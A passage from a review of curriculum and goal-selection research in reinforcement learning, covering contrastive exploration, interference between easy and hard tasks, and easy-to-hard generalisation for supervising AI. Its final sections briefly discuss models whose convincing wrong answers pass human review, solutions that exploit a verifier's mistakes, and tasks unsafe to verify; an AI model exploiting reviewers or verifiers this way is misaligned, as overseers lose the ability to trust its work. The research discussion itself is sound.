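So an agent can benefit from easy goals even when nobody sets them. But if it learns from whatever it reaches, it may still become good at undesirable tasks, such as flipping lids, after designers stop telling it to do them.

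The distinction doesn't explain everything. In Andrychowicz and colleagues' single-target experiments, the arm also learned from many goals it had reached, yet it still learned faster when the commanded goals varied. The learning algorithm probably accounts for much of the difference. Liu and colleagues gave a single hard goal to soft actor-critic, a standard method that learns from rewards, and it rarely reached the goal on any task, with or without relabelling. Rewarding it for progress didn't solve the problem. Contrastive learning also lost most of its advantage when one network processed the state, action and goal together, instead of using separate lists for φ and ψ.

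*DISCOVER* mostly uses another reward-based method, so its success doesn't show that contrastive agents would benefit from the same goals. The evidence so far suggests that setting easier goals considerably helps ordinary reward-based methods but may be unnecessary, or even harmful, for contrastive ones.

### Why an unreached goal can guide exploration

Liu and colleagues couldn't explain why their agents explored so well. Bastankhah, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Demystifying the Mechanisms Behind Emergent Exploration in Goal-conditioned RL*, offer an explanation. They show that, under certain assumptions, a policy trained in this way seeks out states whose lists of numbers resemble the goal's list. They call the resemblance ψ-similarity:

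ψ(s) · ψ(g)

It works like a reward, although nobody designed it as one, and it changes as the agent learns.

We can picture each list as an arrow of length 1. Before training, nearly all the arrows point the same way as the goal's arrow, say upwards, so nearly every state looks like the goal. During training, the agent has to learn to tell the visited states apart, and the upward direction they share doesn't help. The arrows for those states gradually tilt until they lie flat and point in different directions. An arrow 10 degrees from the vertical has a similarity of about 0.98 to the goal, while a flat one has a similarity of 0. The arrows for unvisited states still point upwards, so the agent heads for those states next.

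This changes once the agent finds the goal. Training pairs actions with the states they later led to, which now include the goal, so the states along the successful route become more similar to the goal. The agent then follows that route again instead of exploring.

Bastankhah and colleagues proved the first part, that similarity drops on failed paths, for a simplified case with a fixed goal and evenly spread starting arrows. They also observed both phases in the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle in which a player moves a stack of discs between three places. The agent stored the lists in a table, without a neural network, so the exploration doesn't depend on one. When they replaced the lists with a single number for each pair of states, the agent needed about 100 times as much experience to find the goal.

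In a maze with four rooms, Bastankhah and colleagues compared an agent that always pursued the same goal with one that received a new random goal in each episode. With random goals, the rooms the agent had already searched never lost all their similarity to the true goal, and the agent often got trapped in small areas. The random goals were lists of random numbers, not easier tasks chosen by a person or a program, so the test is stronger evidence against random goals than against a well-planned curriculum.

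In another test, an agent learned only from episodes that a second agent had collected. The learner became reliable when the second agent also pursued the single goal, but not when the second agent used either of two classical exploration methods. Since the learner collected no episodes itself, the benefit came from the kind of experience that pursuing one goal produces.

The same mechanism can mislead an agent that has only one command. When Bastankhah and colleagues moved an agent's starting point closer to the goal during training, the agent went to the nearest area that resembled the goal, even when a shorter path led to the goal itself. They also gave a patch of floor in one room the same list of numbers as the goal. Agents often detoured to the patch, including in episodes where they later reached the real goal, which is a tendency in the sense used earlier.

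An impossible goal has less predictable effects. In Liu and colleagues' maze, the agent seemed to head for the impossible goal and then got stuck. In Bastankhah and colleagues' four-room maze, an agent that used a table instead of a neural network eventually explored the whole maze and then wandered at random.

### Longer tasks and shared goals

Nimonkar and colleagues extended single-goal training to teams. Each agent chooses its own actions, but all pursue one shared outcome, such as defeating every opponent in the strategy game StarCraft II. They tested this approach in five environments against other methods that received a reward only for the final outcome. In four of the environments, only the teams with a single shared goal ever succeeded. In the fifth, these teams won almost three times as often as the best alternative.

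Very long tasks may still require intermediate goals. In *Hyperspherical Contrastive Representations Unlock Planning and Exploration*, Park, Son and colleagues (2026) trained agents to stack up to eight cubes. Two exploration methods that reward curiosity never succeeded in a billion steps. Contrastive learning without waypoints did about as well as the paper's new method on a tower of two cubes, but fell behind when towers were taller or the agent had to use a gripper.

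This method keeps the final goal but works out waypoints on the way to it. It represents the current state and the goal as points on a sphere and places the waypoints along an arc between them. In the simplest case, two waypoints between points 90 degrees apart lie at 30 and 60 degrees. The full method also rotates the points, because getting from one state to another can be harder than coming back. It estimates how many waypoints suit the remaining distance, then aims for the farthest one that the agent seems able to reach.

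On the eight-cube tower, agents made little progress if they always aimed directly at the final goal or used a fixed number of waypoints. When the number could change, the agent learned the task, and it used fewer waypoints as the tower neared completion. The method also had a higher success rate than contrastive learning alone in two mazes where the most distant point was the only goal throughout training.

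Easier goals therefore seem to help with tasks this long, but people don't have to supply them. One drawback is that each waypoint is a direction on the sphere and need not match any particular state, so designers would find it difficult to remove the waypoints they consider undesirable in advance.

Contrastive methods are also poorly suited to goals stated in words. Matthews and colleagues point out that these methods assume each state achieves exactly one goal. Commands in words don't meet this assumption, since one walk in the lava grid can satisfy two of them at once. The single-goal experiments specified goals as states or as measurable features of states, so they don't show that a language-conditioned agent could learn when given only one hard command.

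Matthews and colleagues' own method handles overlapping goals and uses accidental successes. Suppose an agent has never crafted a certain tool on command, but makes one while pursuing another goal. A network that learns about all goals at once can learn rough values for crafting the tool from that episode. When the agent is next told to craft the tool, those values may be enough for it to succeed occasionally, and the ordinary goal-conditioned network can learn from these successes.

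### Filtering goals for desirability

Language models are now used to help choose what agents practise. *Anticipating the Consequences of Curriculum Decisions with Large Language Models* (2026) uses them to predict the results of such choices. In two systems described earlier, *Davinci-Tool* and *From Game Generation to Game Playing*, models write tasks or build games for an agent to practise. These systems check whether the agent completes the task, but an agent can pass that check on a task no one wants it to be good at.

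The selection rules in this section also don't account for whether a goal is desirable. They favour goals with a moderate success rate, goals on which the agent is improving, or goals close to a target. Even the relevance term in *DISCOVER* measures only distance. If the agent had already reached a lava tile next to the goal tile, the formula could give the lava tile a very high score as a training goal.

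Some methods take desirability into account, but they apply it to the agent's behaviour rather than to a list of proposed goals. Yang and colleagues' language model wrote a function that removed the reward for moving south. Bastankhah and colleagues gave every state in one room of their maze the opposite of the goal's list of numbers. The agent avoided that room during and after training and found other ways to the goal. They describe these experiments as preliminary, and the method requires someone to know beforehand which states to avoid. In another test, they combined two goals into one, with a weight for how desirable each was, but they used equal weights, so the test doesn't show how well the agent would follow a strong preference.

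A designer could remove undesirable places from *DISCOVER*'s list before the formula ranks them. The agent would no longer set out for lava, but it would still sometimes walk into lava on its way elsewhere, and relabelling would store those walks as successes at reaching lava. To prevent that, the designer would also have to filter what the agent learns from, which can hurt performance, as the optimistic teacher's results with six lava tiles showed.

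Chan and colleagues' main algorithm filters only the commands, so the agent is never told to enter lava but still benefits from its accidents. Those accidents also give it practice at "Reach red lava".

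## When easy tasks crowd out hard ones

An agent that learns "Reach red lava" by accident gains a skill its designers didn't want, and it may learn other goals less well as a result. All its goals share one network, so every update for one goal changes weights that the others use. This can cause interference, where training on one set of goals slows or reverses learning on another. The recent evidence comes mostly from language models that practise mathematics, puzzles and path-finding. Their designers want them to solve every problem, so none of the easy problems is undesired, but interference would work the same way if some were.

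### How little a rare success teaches

Consider a policy with a single adjustable number, θ, that answers one problem either rightly or wrongly. A logistic policy gives the right answer with probability

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−θ))

If a right answer earns 1 and a wrong answer 0, the expected reward is p. Policy-gradient methods, the family that includes group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), change θ in proportion to the slope of the expected reward:

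dp/dθ = p(1 − p)

The factor p appears because the policy earns a reward only when it answers correctly, which happens a fraction p of the time. The factor 1 − p shrinks as the policy nears certainty and has less left to learn.

GRPO learns only from groups of attempts that contain both a success and a failure. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, the chance of such a group with eight attempts is 1 − p⁸ − (1 − p)⁸.

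| Success rate p | Slope p(1 − p) | Chance that eight attempts are mixed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.001 | 0.8% |
| 0.01 | 0.01 | 7.7% |
| 0.3 | 0.21 | 94% |
| 0.9 | 0.09 | 57% |
| 0.999 | 0.001 | 0.8% |

Both columns show how little the policy learns from tasks it rarely solves. At a success rate of 0.001, more than 99 in 100 groups provide no learning signal, and the average update is about 210 times smaller than at 0.3. GRPO gives rare successes more weight by dividing by the group's standard deviation, but with groups of eight the average update is still about 156 times smaller.

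Small differences in slope add up to large differences in learning time. If θ rises at a rate proportional to the slope, going from 30 to 50 per cent success takes 3.6 units of time. Going from 0.1 to 50 per cent takes about 1,013 units, about half of which pass before success reaches 0.2 per cent.

None of this is interference yet, because if the easy and hard problems had separate weights, the hard one would improve just as slowly without the easy one.

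### Ray interference

Schaul, Borsa and colleagues at DeepMind proposed in *Ray Interference* (2019) that slow starts and shared weights make each other worse. They study a learner that sees one of two contexts and picks one of two actions. Action 1 is right in context 1, and action 2 is right in context 2. The policy has a separate weight for each context and one shared weight that represents a general preference for action 1 over action 2. Each reward in context 1 strengthens this preference, which makes a mistake in context 2 more likely.

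Let J₁ and J₂ be the success rates in the two contexts. Under policy-gradient training, J₂ changes at the rate

2 · J₂²(1 − J₂)² − J₁(1 − J₁) · J₂(1 − J₂)

The first term is the gain from the learner's own rewards in context 2. The second is the loss caused by learning in context 1. The formula for J₁ is the same with the two contexts swapped.

Suppose the learner starts with a success rate of 30 per cent in context 1, the easy one, and 0.1 per cent in context 2, the hard one. In context 2, the gain is 0.000002 and the loss is 0.00021, about a hundred times as large, so the learner gets worse there while it improves in context 1. According to the equations, by the time it succeeds 99 per cent of the time in context 1, its success rate in context 2 has fallen from 1 in 1,000 to about 1 in 15,000. It begins to improve in context 2 only when it has almost nothing left to learn in context 1.

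Schaul and colleagues call this ray interference, because their plot of the learning paths looks a little like a ray (the fish). It occurs only when the tasks push shared weights in opposite directions and the learner's current performance determines how much it can learn. Without shared weights, the long plateaus mostly disappear. They also disappear if the learner is told the right action in each context, because the size of the update then depends on 1 − p instead of p(1 − p) and is largest when performance is worst.

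With eight competing contexts, the learner mastered the last few one at a time, and each plateau lasted exponentially longer than the one before. Schaul and colleagues warn that curricula based on recent learning progress can worsen these plateaus, because they send the learner back to whatever it is already learning. But they stress that many complex tasks show no plateaus, and that shared weights can help learning as well as harm it.

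The agents in the lava grid only weakly met the two conditions. Lava commands and goal commands both train steering, so many updates from one should also help with the other. Deep Q-learning also learns from a replay buffer that includes old and random moves, so what the agent can learn depends less on its current performance. Language models trained with GRPO learn almost entirely from their own latest attempts, so the danger is greater for them.

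### Easy and hard mathematics problems in one mixture

Qu and colleagues looked for this effect in a language model with 4 billion parameters. They collected 256 hard problems, which the model had failed in all 128 attempts at each, and added 256 easy ones, which it solved about 30 per cent of the time. If skills from the easy problems carried over, the model should have solved more of the hard ones than it did when trained on those alone.

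When the model trained on a mixture of easy and hard problems, the share of hard problems it could solve rose faster at first than in training on hard problems alone, but levelled off at a lower value. When the added problems were ones the model already solved about 60 per cent of the time, it ended up solving even fewer hard ones.

The table shows the results, including for a method that adds guidance to the hard problems. AIME 2025 is a mathematics competition whose difficulty overlaps with the easy set's.

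| Training problems | Hard problems, pass@1 | Hard problems, pass@16 | AIME 2025, pass@1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.6% | 7.4% | 48.1% |
| 256 hard | 13.6% | 32.9% | 49.6% |
| 256 hard, 256 easy | 8.2% | 23.8% | 57.2% |
| 256 hard, 1,000 easy | 2.2% | 25.1% | 61.9% |
| 256 hard with guidance | 15.5% | 42.5% | 53.1% |
| 256 hard with guidance, 1,000 easy | 14.0% | 36.4% | 62.0% |

With 1,000 easy problems in the training mixture, the model solved the hard ones on only 2.2 per cent of single attempts, compared with 13.6 per cent when it trained on the hard problems alone. It still improved on the hard set, where its pass@16 more than tripled during training. The easy problems also made it much better at AIME, so a designer who cared mainly about competition problems of that level would prefer the mixture.

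Part of the decline may have occurred because hard problems made up only a fifth of the largest mixture, so the model probably made fewer attempts at each. The two-problem test described earlier, in which an easy but unrelated problem slowed learning on a hard one, suggests that this isn't the whole explanation. Qu and colleagues ran the test with two different easy problems, one with text similar to the hard problem's and an unrelated one with text as different as possible. The model solved both about equally often before training, and both took attempts away from the hard problem, but only the unrelated one severely delayed learning.

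It's less clear whether the related problem helped. The paper's main text describes slightly faster learning than with the hard problem alone, but a figure caption describes slower learning. The test used only one hard problem, so it shows how interference can happen but doesn't measure how common it is.

### Starting partway through a solution

The guidance comes from human-written solutions. Qu and colleagues cut each solution at evenly spaced points and look for the shortest opening from which the untrained model succeeds at least once. They add this opening to the problem, with an instruction to build on it. If no opening works, they use a random one shorter than a quarter of the solution. The model then trains on equal numbers of guided and unguided problems.

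The guided version is an easier task, but it leads directly to the hard one, like starting a robot arm with the box already in its gripper. Once the model can finish a problem from partway through, it only has to reach a similar point without help.

Qu and colleagues tested this explanation by telling the model not to repeat or rephrase anything in the opening, so that its guided attempts had less in common with unguided ones. With this instruction, the model solved more of the guided problems than before but fewer of the unguided ones. Practice on an easier version therefore seems to help most when the model uses the same ideas as it would on the hard version.

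After the model was trained to imitate the full solutions, its success rate on single attempts was only 2 per cent on the hard problems and fell from 48 to 34 per cent on AIME. Other ways to encourage exploration also did little for the hard problems. Rewarding more varied output made the output increasingly random, and directly optimising pass@k led the model to solve fewer problems than ordinary training did.

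*Cog-DRIFT* (2026) describes turning a hard problem into a multiple-choice or fill-in-the-blank question, which is another way to make it easier without changing its subject. Models that learned from these versions also improved on the original open-ended questions.

### A path-finding task that needed easier problems

In another experiment, easier problems were the only thing that worked. Prakash and Buvanesh (2025), in *What Can You Do When You Have Zero Rewards During RL?*, gave a 1.5-billion-parameter model a list of connections between numbered points. The connections form a star, with branches running out from a centre, and the model has to write out the path from the centre to the end of one branch. The hard version has ten branches of ten points each, counting the centre. The untrained model never solved it.

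Ordinary policy-gradient training failed, and so did three methods meant for rare rewards. One rewards each step by estimating the chance of success before and after it. When both estimates are zero, no step looks better than any other. Another encourages varied attempts, but it didn't produce a single correct path.

Prakash and Buvanesh then left the algorithm alone and replaced half of the training problems with easier ones.

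| Added to the hard problems | Result on the hard problems |
|---|---|
| Nothing | Not solved |
| Five branches of five points | Solved |
| Two branches of five points | Not solved |
| Five branches of two points | Not solved |
| All three easier versions | Solved |

With either of the two very easy versions, the average training reward stopped rising at about 0.5 because the model had learned the easy half of the problems and none of the hard half, as originally feared. The model's written reasoning shows that after practice with two branches, it often tried only two branches of a hard problem before answering. In the version with two points per branch, the target is directly connected to the centre, so the model could look the answer up in the list and never learned to search.

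The middling version requires the model to follow a branch to its end, go back and try another. A model trained only on these problems solved about 65 per cent of the hard ones. The study used groups of five attempts, and at that success rate 88 per cent of groups contain both a success and a failure. Training on an equal mix of middling and hard problems raised the success rate to about 85 per cent.

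The very easy problems did no lasting damage when medium ones were also present. Prakash and Buvanesh therefore recommend including problems of every available difficulty, because designers often can't tell beforehand which ones will help. They tested this advice on one model and one kind of puzzle, where every difficulty level requires variations on the same search.

### How far apart the levels are

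The two studies seem to give opposite advice, but the gaps in difficulty between their problems differ. *On the Emergence of Implicit Curriculum in RLVR Learning Dynamics* (Huang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) offers a theory of when progress at one level of difficulty carries over to the next in reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), where a program checks each answer.

In their model task, a network receives a starting state and a list of L operations, and must apply them in order. It gets a reward only if the final state is correct. It can already carry out any single operation, so it only has to learn which one comes next.

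In a simplified model where each step succeeds with probability q, a task of L steps succeeds with probability q^L, and the learning signal is roughly proportional to q^L · (1 − q). Every task relies on the same step, so practicing a task of any length raises q for all of them.

| Success per step | 5 steps | 15 steps | 45 steps | 500 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 33% | 3.5% | 0.004% | Almost 0 |
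| 0.90 | 59% | 21% | 0.9% | Almost 0 |
| 0.98 | 90% | 74% | 40% | 0.004% |

In a mixture of 5-, 15- and 45-step tasks, the agent begins to succeed at the 15-step tasks while it still has plenty to learn from the 5-step ones. Training on the 15-step tasks then raises q far enough for the agent to begin succeeding at the 45-step tasks. Huang and colleagues call this a relay. If the mixture contained only 5- and 500-step tasks, the agent would already succeed in 90 per cent of its attempts at the short tasks when it succeeded in about one in 24,000 attempts at the long ones. Training on the short tasks would keep raising q, but more and more slowly.

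The theory measures the spacing by the difficulty ratio, R, which is the length of one level divided by the length of the level below. It treats a level as mastered at 99 per cent success and as visible at 1 per cent, and calculates how long the network waits between mastering one level and making visible progress on the next. Apart from factors common to both cases, the wait grows as

- d^(C − 1) if R is very large
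- at most d^((1 − C/(C + R)) · C − 1) if R is moderate

where d is the number of possible states and C is a constant that depends on the network's earlier training. If C were 10, the exponent would be 9 for levels that are very far apart, at most 4 for R = 10 and at most about 0.7 for R = 2. Once progress on a level becomes visible, the network masters it quickly in either case.

A small simulation was consistent with this. When a network trained on tasks of 5, 15 and 45 steps (R = 3), it moved from each level to the next with only short delays. When it trained on tasks of 5 and 35 steps (R = 7), it never made visible progress on the 35-step tasks, even though they were shorter than the 45-step tasks in the first set.

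Huang and colleagues then trained language models to multiply two N-digit numbers. Each answer earned a reward of 1 if it was exactly right and 0 otherwise, and each run lasted 1,000 updates. The 1.5-billion-parameter model learned the task within about 100 updates when trained only on three-digit or only on four-digit problems, but it scored zero throughout the run when trained only on five-digit problems.

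| Model | Close levels | Distant levels |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion parameters | 3, 4, 5, 6, 7, 8 and 9 digits | 3, 6 and 9 digits |
| 4 billion parameters | 4, 6 and 10 digits | 4, 10 and 18 digits |

When the difficulty levels were close together, the models learned each number of digits soon after the one below it and made some progress on the hardest. When the levels were far apart, the models took a long time to improve on the second level, and their success rate on the hardest stayed at zero. The smaller model's hardest level was nine digits in both mixtures, making up a seventh of the problems in the close mixture and a third in the distant one. The model therefore made more progress on nine-digit problems in the close mixture, with less than half as much direct practice.

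The comparison for the larger model is weaker, because 18-digit multiplication is much harder than 10-digit multiplication however the levels are spaced. No single ratio between levels counts as too large, either. The larger model handled a jump from six to ten digits, while the smaller one had trouble with a jump from three to six.

### Applying the theory to the two experiments

The path-finding results fit this account. A thorough search of the hard star visits up to 90 points beyond the centre. The middling star has 20 such points and the very easy stars have eight and five, so the very easy problems were two to four times as far from the target as the middling ones. But the very easy problems also allowed shortcuts, and the experiment can't separate the effect of the shortcuts from the effect of distance.

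In the mathematics mixture, the model solved the easy problems 30 or 60 per cent of the time and the hard ones almost never, and there were no problems of intermediate difficulty. Guidance filled this gap with versions of the hard problems that the model could occasionally solve. This makes the theory a plausible explanation of the results, but Qu and colleagues didn't test whether a graded series of ordinary problems would have worked as well.

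Such a series might fail because a hard mathematics problem isn't always a longer version of an easy one. It may depend on a rarely used theorem, which practice with familiar steps doesn't teach. Huang and colleagues acknowledge this limit, since the levels in their theory differ only in length. They also leave out the direct competition between tasks that *Ray Interference* describes. In a real mixture, the easy tasks can be too different from the hard ones to help and can also push shared weights in the wrong direction.

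The lava experiment had favourable conditions on both counts, because its goals were close to the lava in difficulty and needed the same steering.

### Easy problems first, or all levels together

*A Model-Driven Approach for Developing Families of Reinforcement Learning Environments* (2026) shows that a curriculum's success can depend on where it starts. It describes agents that don't use language and six environments of increasing difficulty, E1 to E6. Agents that started at E1, E2, E3 or E4 and worked upwards all reached 100 per cent success on E6, but an agent that started at E5 and one that trained only on E6 never succeeded there. The three easiest environments were therefore unnecessary here.

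In *Reasoning Depth and Environment Complexity*, Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2026) compared training in easy-to-hard order with training on a uniform mixture of difficulties. They trained a small language model on stories about people who exchange objects, such as a red ball that passes from Alice to Dave. Stories are harder when the object changes hands more often or more distracting events surround it. All versions had the same training budget.

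The uniform mixture did best across the whole range of difficulty. A three-stage schedule did worse, and a six-stage one did worse still. Zhu and colleagues attribute this to the model forgetting what it learned in earlier stages and spending time adapting after each change. The staged schedules did help with harder stories, so a designer who cared only about those might still choose one.

The evidence on whether to practise easy tasks first is mixed. *On the Generalization Gap in Self-Evolving Language Model Reasoning* (2026) reports that this order helped with logic puzzles. A model that practised puzzles about two or three people before moving to four or five reached an average accuracy of 44.8 per cent, compared with 41.2 per cent for random mixing and 31.0 per cent before training. Most of the gain came from the practice itself, and the order added 3.6 percentage points.

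Starting with easy puzzles may have had a further benefit when the model judged its own answers, since a model judges simple puzzles more reliably and so receives fewer false rewards early on. But the easy-first order helped just as consistently when the rewards were correct, so better judgement can't be the only reason.

For programming, *A Deep Dive into Scaling RL for Code Generation with Synthetic Data and Curricula* (2026) tests whether the difficulty levels should be variants of the same problem. It compares training on chains of easy, medium and hard problems derived from one another with training on unconnected problems that have the same spread of difficulty. The chains mildly improved results on medium and hard problems, and the benefit depended on how the schedule balanced the levels. A similar spread of difficulty is evidently useful even when the problems aren't directly linked.

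### When similar problems don't help

Similarity between problems can also hurt learning. *Prompt Interference in LLM Post-Training* (2026) illustrates this with a simple model in which easy problems need one answer and hard problems need another. The policy initially favors the easy answer. If it represents an easy and a hard problem in nearly the same way, rewarding it on the easy problem makes it more likely to answer the hard one incorrectly. In the lava grid, the commands "Reach red lava" and "Reach red goal" would interfere in this way if the network responded to "red" but not to the last word.

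Tasks from very different fields can interfere too. Cai, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Advancing General-Purpose Reasoning Models with Modular Gradient Surgery*, trained models on mathematics and open-ended chat. When mathematics came first, the model scored 9.6 points lower on chat than one trained only on chat. When chat came first, the loss on mathematics was only 1.3 points. Mathematics training made the model's output less varied, so it had fewer kinds of reply to learn from when it moved on to chat.

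Mixing the two subjects didn't solve the problem. Even when 90 per cent of the training was in mathematics, the model did worse at mathematics than one trained only on mathematics. Cai and colleagues found that updates for the two subjects often pointed in opposing directions, so they removed the conflicting component of each update, handling each part of the network separately. When training combined chat, mathematics and instruction following, this raised average scores by 4.3 points for one model and 4.5 for another.

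Training on one subject doesn't always interfere with another, however. *When RL Suppresses Its Own Vocabulary* (2026) describes a 7-billion-parameter model that practised only logic puzzles after its initial training. Its pass@32 on a set of very hard mathematics problems rose from 16 to 36 per cent. Some of the gain may have come from the worked examples it imitated before reinforcement learning. The model also never had to learn both subjects at once, so the puzzles couldn't take practice away from mathematics.

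### Problems that stay hard after a success

Both the gradient arithmetic and the relay suggest that a hard problem becomes learnable once the model succeeds at it often enough. Chen, He and Zhao (2026), in *The Unlearnability Phenomenon in RLVR for Language Models*, found many exceptions. They trained three small models on mathematics and tracked the problems that each model initially solved less than 10 per cent of the time. Of the problems a model solved at least once during training, about half improved smoothly, while the success rate on the rest was still below 10 per cent at the end.

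Chen and colleagues saved correct answers and reused them so that every group of eight attempts contained exactly one, but the stubborn problems still didn't improve, so a lack of successes can't explain the problem. Competition from easier problems can't be the main cause either, because the gap remained when they trained a model on the stubborn problems alone, with groups of 64 attempts.

Many of the correct answers rested on faulty reasoning. In one problem, the model had to find the volume of a region in space. It mistook the region for a square, calculated an area of 256, multiplied this by an eighth without justification, and got 32, the correct answer. Rewarding that answer reinforces steps that don't help with other problems. When GPT-5-mini rated the reasoning behind correct answers, it gave much lower ratings on problems the model failed to learn than on those the model later learned.

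Chen and colleagues also compared the direction in which each problem's correct answers would change the network. These directions were similar for easy problems. The directions for persistently hard problems had little similarity to those for easy problems or to each other, so learning other problems barely helped with them. This is a lack of transfer, whereas in ray interference the learner gets worse at the hard task.

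Easier steps towards these problems didn't help much. The researchers asked GPT-5 to write similar problems with the same solution strategy, and to break each original problem into smaller parts whose answers would lead directly to the full solution. The model being trained learned the smaller parts readily but still failed to combine them. The similar problems looked almost identical to a reader, but training on them often changed the network in quite different directions. Training on easier problems first didn't improve the model's reasoning on the original problems either.

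More training before reinforcement learning may be a better remedy. Chen and colleagues examined two versions of a model that had been further trained on 20 billion tokens of selected text, and found that hard problems produced updates closer in direction to those from other problems. They didn't train these versions with reinforcement learning, so it's unclear how many of the hard problems would have become learnable.

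## Supervising easy tasks and relying on transfer to hard ones

In the mathematics and path-finding experiments, a program could check any answer, including answers to problems the model never solved. Some tasks have no such check. For example, if an AI system writes a long argument that another system is safe, its readers may be unable to tell whether the argument is right. One proposal is to train the system on easier tasks that people can check, and rely on what it learns there to improve its work on harder ones. Researchers call this easy-to-hard generalisation.

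The easy tasks here are desirable, unlike the lava commands, but a failure of transfer would do more damage. In the lava grid, agents could add to what they had learned from the lava through rewards for reaching the desired goals. If nobody can check the hard task, nobody can reward success on it, and the agent has only what transfers from the easy tasks.

### Hard to solve and hard to check

Most current training relies on people to show an AI system what to do or to judge its answers. Alignment, the work of making AI do what its designers intend, might be hard because people would have to oversee systems smarter than themselves, which is the first reason given in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*. Overseeing less capable systems should be much easier. Experts already struggle with some questions, such as specialised physics problems on which people with or studying for doctorates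 make errors up to 40 per cent of the time (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2024, *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Easy Training Data for Hard Tasks*).

*Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the UK AI Security Institute, distinguishes crisp tasks, which have clear criteria for success, from fuzzy ones, which don't. A fuzzy task can still be easy to supervise. For example, people immediately recognise a bus in a picture, even though it's hard to define exactly what makes the picture show one. The difficult cases are fuzzy tasks on which human judgement is systematically wrong, such as deciding what a set of experiments implies about a new system's safety.

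Suppose a model's answers to a research question are right 40 per cent of the time, wrong but convincing another 40 per cent, and obviously wrong the other 20 per cent. If a program could check the answers, the model would have plenty of successes and failures to learn from. But human reviewers would approve both the right answers and the convincing wrong ones. Training on their approval could eliminate the obvious errors, but half of the remaining answers would still be wrong, and reviewers are worst at spotting those errors.

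More attempts, or hints from a human solution, can help a model find an answer to a problem it has never solved, but they don't help anyone recognise the right answer when nobody can check it.

A third kind of task has a definite outcome that is dangerous to observe. *Automating alignment may be harder than automating capabilities*, a note for the institute's alignment team, calls such tasks "unsafe to verify". For example, researchers could learn whether a system would cause serious harm by giving it the opportunity, but they can't safely run that test.

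### How much of the gap easy examples close

Hase and colleagues tested easy-to-hard generalisation on questions with known answers. Their main model was Llama-2 with 70 billion parameters, which had learned to predict text but had no further training in answering questions. They usually put eight or ten solved examples in its prompt. In other tests, they trained the model, or a simple classifier on top of it, on 160 examples.

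They compared accuracy on the same hard questions after easy examples, after hard examples and after none. Their measure, the supervision gap recovered, is

(easy − none) / (hard − none)

If a model answers 50 per cent of the hard questions correctly without examples, 57 per cent with easy examples and 60 per cent with hard ones, easy examples provide 7 of the 10 percentage points gained from hard ones, or 70 per cent. A value of 100 per cent would mean that easy examples helped as much as hard ones, not that the model answered every question correctly.

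With examples in the prompt, the model recovered between 70 and 100 per cent of the gap on all four sets of questions.

| Questions | Easy examples | Hard test | Gap recovered, with 95% margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| School science | Grades 3 to 5 | Grade 8 | 96% ± 10 |
| Science and mathematics | High school | College | 97% ± 59 |
| General knowledge | Combine 1 or 2 facts | Combine 4 or 5 facts | 72% ± 93 |
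| Arithmetic word problems | 2 or 3 steps | 6 to 11 steps | 79% ± 60 |

Only the first estimate is precise, and the general-knowledge result is compatible with no transfer at all. One reason for the imprecision is that the gap was often small. On questions of all levels, examples raised accuracy by only about 6 to 10 points in every set but the word problems. If hard examples add two points, a one-point error in the score for easy examples changes the recovered share by 50 percentage points.

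Hase and colleagues think the examples drew out knowledge the model had gained from earlier training, and they don't conclude that it learned new skills. They also tried trivially simple questions in the same format to test whether the examples merely showed the model the answer format. Accuracy on hard questions still depended on which examples the model was given, so format alone can't explain the results.

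Transfer weakened as the gap in difficulty grew. On college questions, the model recovered 97 per cent with high-school examples, 74 per cent with eighth-grade examples and 57 per cent with third-grade examples. The eighth-grade and third-grade examples came from a different collection of questions, so the change of source may account for part of the decline.

Easy examples can be the better choice when hard ones cost more to label or are mislabelled more often. Hase and colleagues assumed that a hard example costs twice as much to label as an easy one, and found that spending the same budget on easy examples gave higher accuracy on hard questions more often than not. On the college questions, easy examples also did better when 10 per cent of the easy labels and 20 per cent of the hard labels were wrong.

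### A verifier trained on easy problems

Sun, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Easy-to-Hard Generalization*, started from the idea that judging a solution is often easier than producing one. They used competition mathematics problems at five levels of difficulty, training with solutions and answers for levels 1 to 3 but only the questions for levels 4 and 5. They trained a generator model to write solutions and a verifier model to judge whether each step was correct. The verifier then scored solutions to problems harder than any it had learned from.

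These scores can be used in a weighted vote, which adds up the scores for each answer. Suppose the generator writes five solutions. Three give the answer 12, and the verifier scores them 0.1, 0.2 and 0.1. Two give 15 and score 0.8 and 0.7. The answer 12 wins a simple majority vote, but 15 wins the weighted vote by 1.5 to 0.4. Sun and colleagues found that weighting helped more on hard problems than on easy ones. With 1,024 solutions per problem, a system with 34 billion parameters solved 52.5 per cent of 500 test problems from all five levels.

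Choosing the solution with the highest verifier score worked less well than weighted voting. Sun and colleagues suspect that choosing by top score exploits the verifier's mistakes, since a wrong solution can rank first if it has a feature that the verifier scores too highly.

The scores can also serve as rewards in reinforcement learning. A generator with 7 billion parameters trained this way reached 34.0 per cent on the test, compared with 33.0 per cent for the best earlier method, which used answers from all levels. The table shows the results for two sets of training data.

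| Generator | Levels 1 to 3 | Levels 4 and 5 | All levels |
|---|---|---|---|
| First data set, before reinforcement learning | 28.2% | 12.2% | 19.8% |
| First data set, after | 45.4% | 14.9% | 29.4% |
| Second data set, before | 44.1% | 14.9% | 28.8% |
| Second data set, after | 53.8% | 16.0% | 34.0% |

Most of the improvement was on easy problems. The percentages imply that 262 of the 500 test problems were hard, so the generator solved only seven more hard problems in the first case and three more in the second.

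It's also unclear how much the generator gained from training on hard questions with the verifier. When it was trained only on easy questions, with rewards for correct final answers, it solved 14.1 and 15.3 per cent of the hard problems, nearly as many as in the table. With another training method, which uses pairs of better and worse solutions, adding hard questions lowered success on hard problems from 16.0 to 10.7 per cent. The verifier was evidently more useful for choosing among finished solutions than for training the generator to write better ones.

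Known answers to hard problems still played a small part, because Sun and colleagues chose which version of each generator to keep based on its accuracy on a separate set of problems from all five levels. Designers couldn't do this for a task that nobody can check.

Verifiers also improved results on programming problems. A 34-billion-parameter model trained only on introductory problems, writing one program per problem, passed every test on 3.3 per cent of interview-level problems and on none of the competition problems. When a verifier, also trained only on introductory problems, chose the best of 16 programs, these figures rose to 10.7 and 3.0 per cent.

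### Hard for people and hard for models

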